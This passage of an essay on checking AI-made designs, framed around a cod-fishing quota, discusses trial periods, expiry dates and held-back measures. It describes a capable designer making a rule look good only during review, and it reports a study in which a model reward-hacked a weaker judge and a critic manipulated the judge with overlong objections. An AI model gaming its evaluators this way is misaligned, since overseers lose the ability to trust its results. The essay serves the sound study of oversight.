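People checking a design won't necessarily notice its worst mistakes. Raz compared this to adding up thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal part and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even though the error may be tiny. But a total that is wrong by thousands may look reasonable until someone redoes the sum.

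### Trial periods and expiry dates

Trial periods let people see a design's results before they commit to it. From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to cross a boundary around the inner city. Most residents had opposed the charge, but traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and in September a narrow majority in the city voted to keep it. Voters could judge the results without understanding a traffic model. However, most voters in the surrounding towns that held their own referendums opposed the charge, so the verdict on a trial also depends on who gets to vote.

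Stockholm could see the effect within weeks. Cod stocks respond more slowly and vary from year to year under any rule. Suppose a good rule produces a healthy spring stock in 80 per cent of years and a bad one in 50 per cent, and each year is independent of the last. If the skippers run a three-year trial and keep any rule that produces at least two healthy years, they will keep 90 per cent of good rules but also half of the bad ones. If they wait fifteen years and require at least ten healthy ones, they will keep 94 per cent of good rules and 15 per cent of bad ones. Trials in five similar bays could provide the same amount of evidence in three years, as long as one bad winter didn't affect them all.

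An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless people renew it. This would weaken the two large-boat owners who could block any change under the nine-vote rule. If the quota lapses after five years and takes nine votes to renew, they have to persuade seven others. But if a lapse would leave the bay with no quota, anyone who would benefit from unlimited fishing can demand large concessions in return for a vote to renew.

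Designers can also choose an expiry date that suits them. The US Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on Congress or the president. It expired on 3 March 1801, the day before the next president took office, so the politicians who passed it could prosecute their critics without leaving their opponents the same power. A legislature may also remove an expiry date later. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

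A more capable designer could make a rule look good only while people are judging it. If the quota comes up for renewal after five years, the designer can allow fishing that does no visible harm until the sixth year. It might also persuade the skippers to rely on a misleading measure, such as the weight of cod that are too young to spawn, which brings back Rost's regress.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. After a while, the share of correct answers fell even as the rewards kept rising, because the model was getting better at producing wrong answers that the judge accepted. It had learned to exploit the way people measured it, without any plan to deceive them.

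The researchers then had the model also act as a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, up from 72.6 without the critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. But in early trials the critic learned to manipulate the judge by writing longer and longer objections until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the objections, and they acknowledge that this can stop the critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

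They could tell that the judge was being fooled because they had kept an answer key out of the training. The skippers could similarly hold back a measure from the designer. Each spring they might draw lots to choose a few places in the bay and pay divers to count the young cod there. Even a clever designer can't predict a fair lottery, so it would have trouble making only those places look healthy. The skippers would still have to know that young cod were worth counting, but they could learn that from a rival economist more easily than they could learn to write the quota.

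### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure how far people's ability to check designs exceeds their ability to make them. They would collect several hundred sound fishing quotas and have AI systems of increasing ability plant a flaw in half of them. The flaws would be errors on the page, missing clauses, or wording that favoured one boat. Skippers would examine the drafts alone, with a single AI adviser, or with critics from a different developer. They would earn money for each flaw they found and lose some for each false accusation.

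If skippers with critics kept finding most of the missing clauses as the drafters improved, people could safely use designers much more capable than themselves. If the skippers still found errors in the written clauses but missed more and more of the omissions, people would need to rely on trials and expiry dates to deal with whatever the text left out.

A second experiment could test how well the trials protect people. A designer would run a simulated bay for five years, knowing which measure the skippers would use to decide on renewal. The researchers would then record the state of the cod over the following twenty years. If more capable designers scored higher on the skippers' measure but left fewer cod at the end, trials would give less protection as designers became more capable, even though people would need it more. The researchers could then repeat the test with measures chosen by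 lot after the five years, to see whether that restored the protection.
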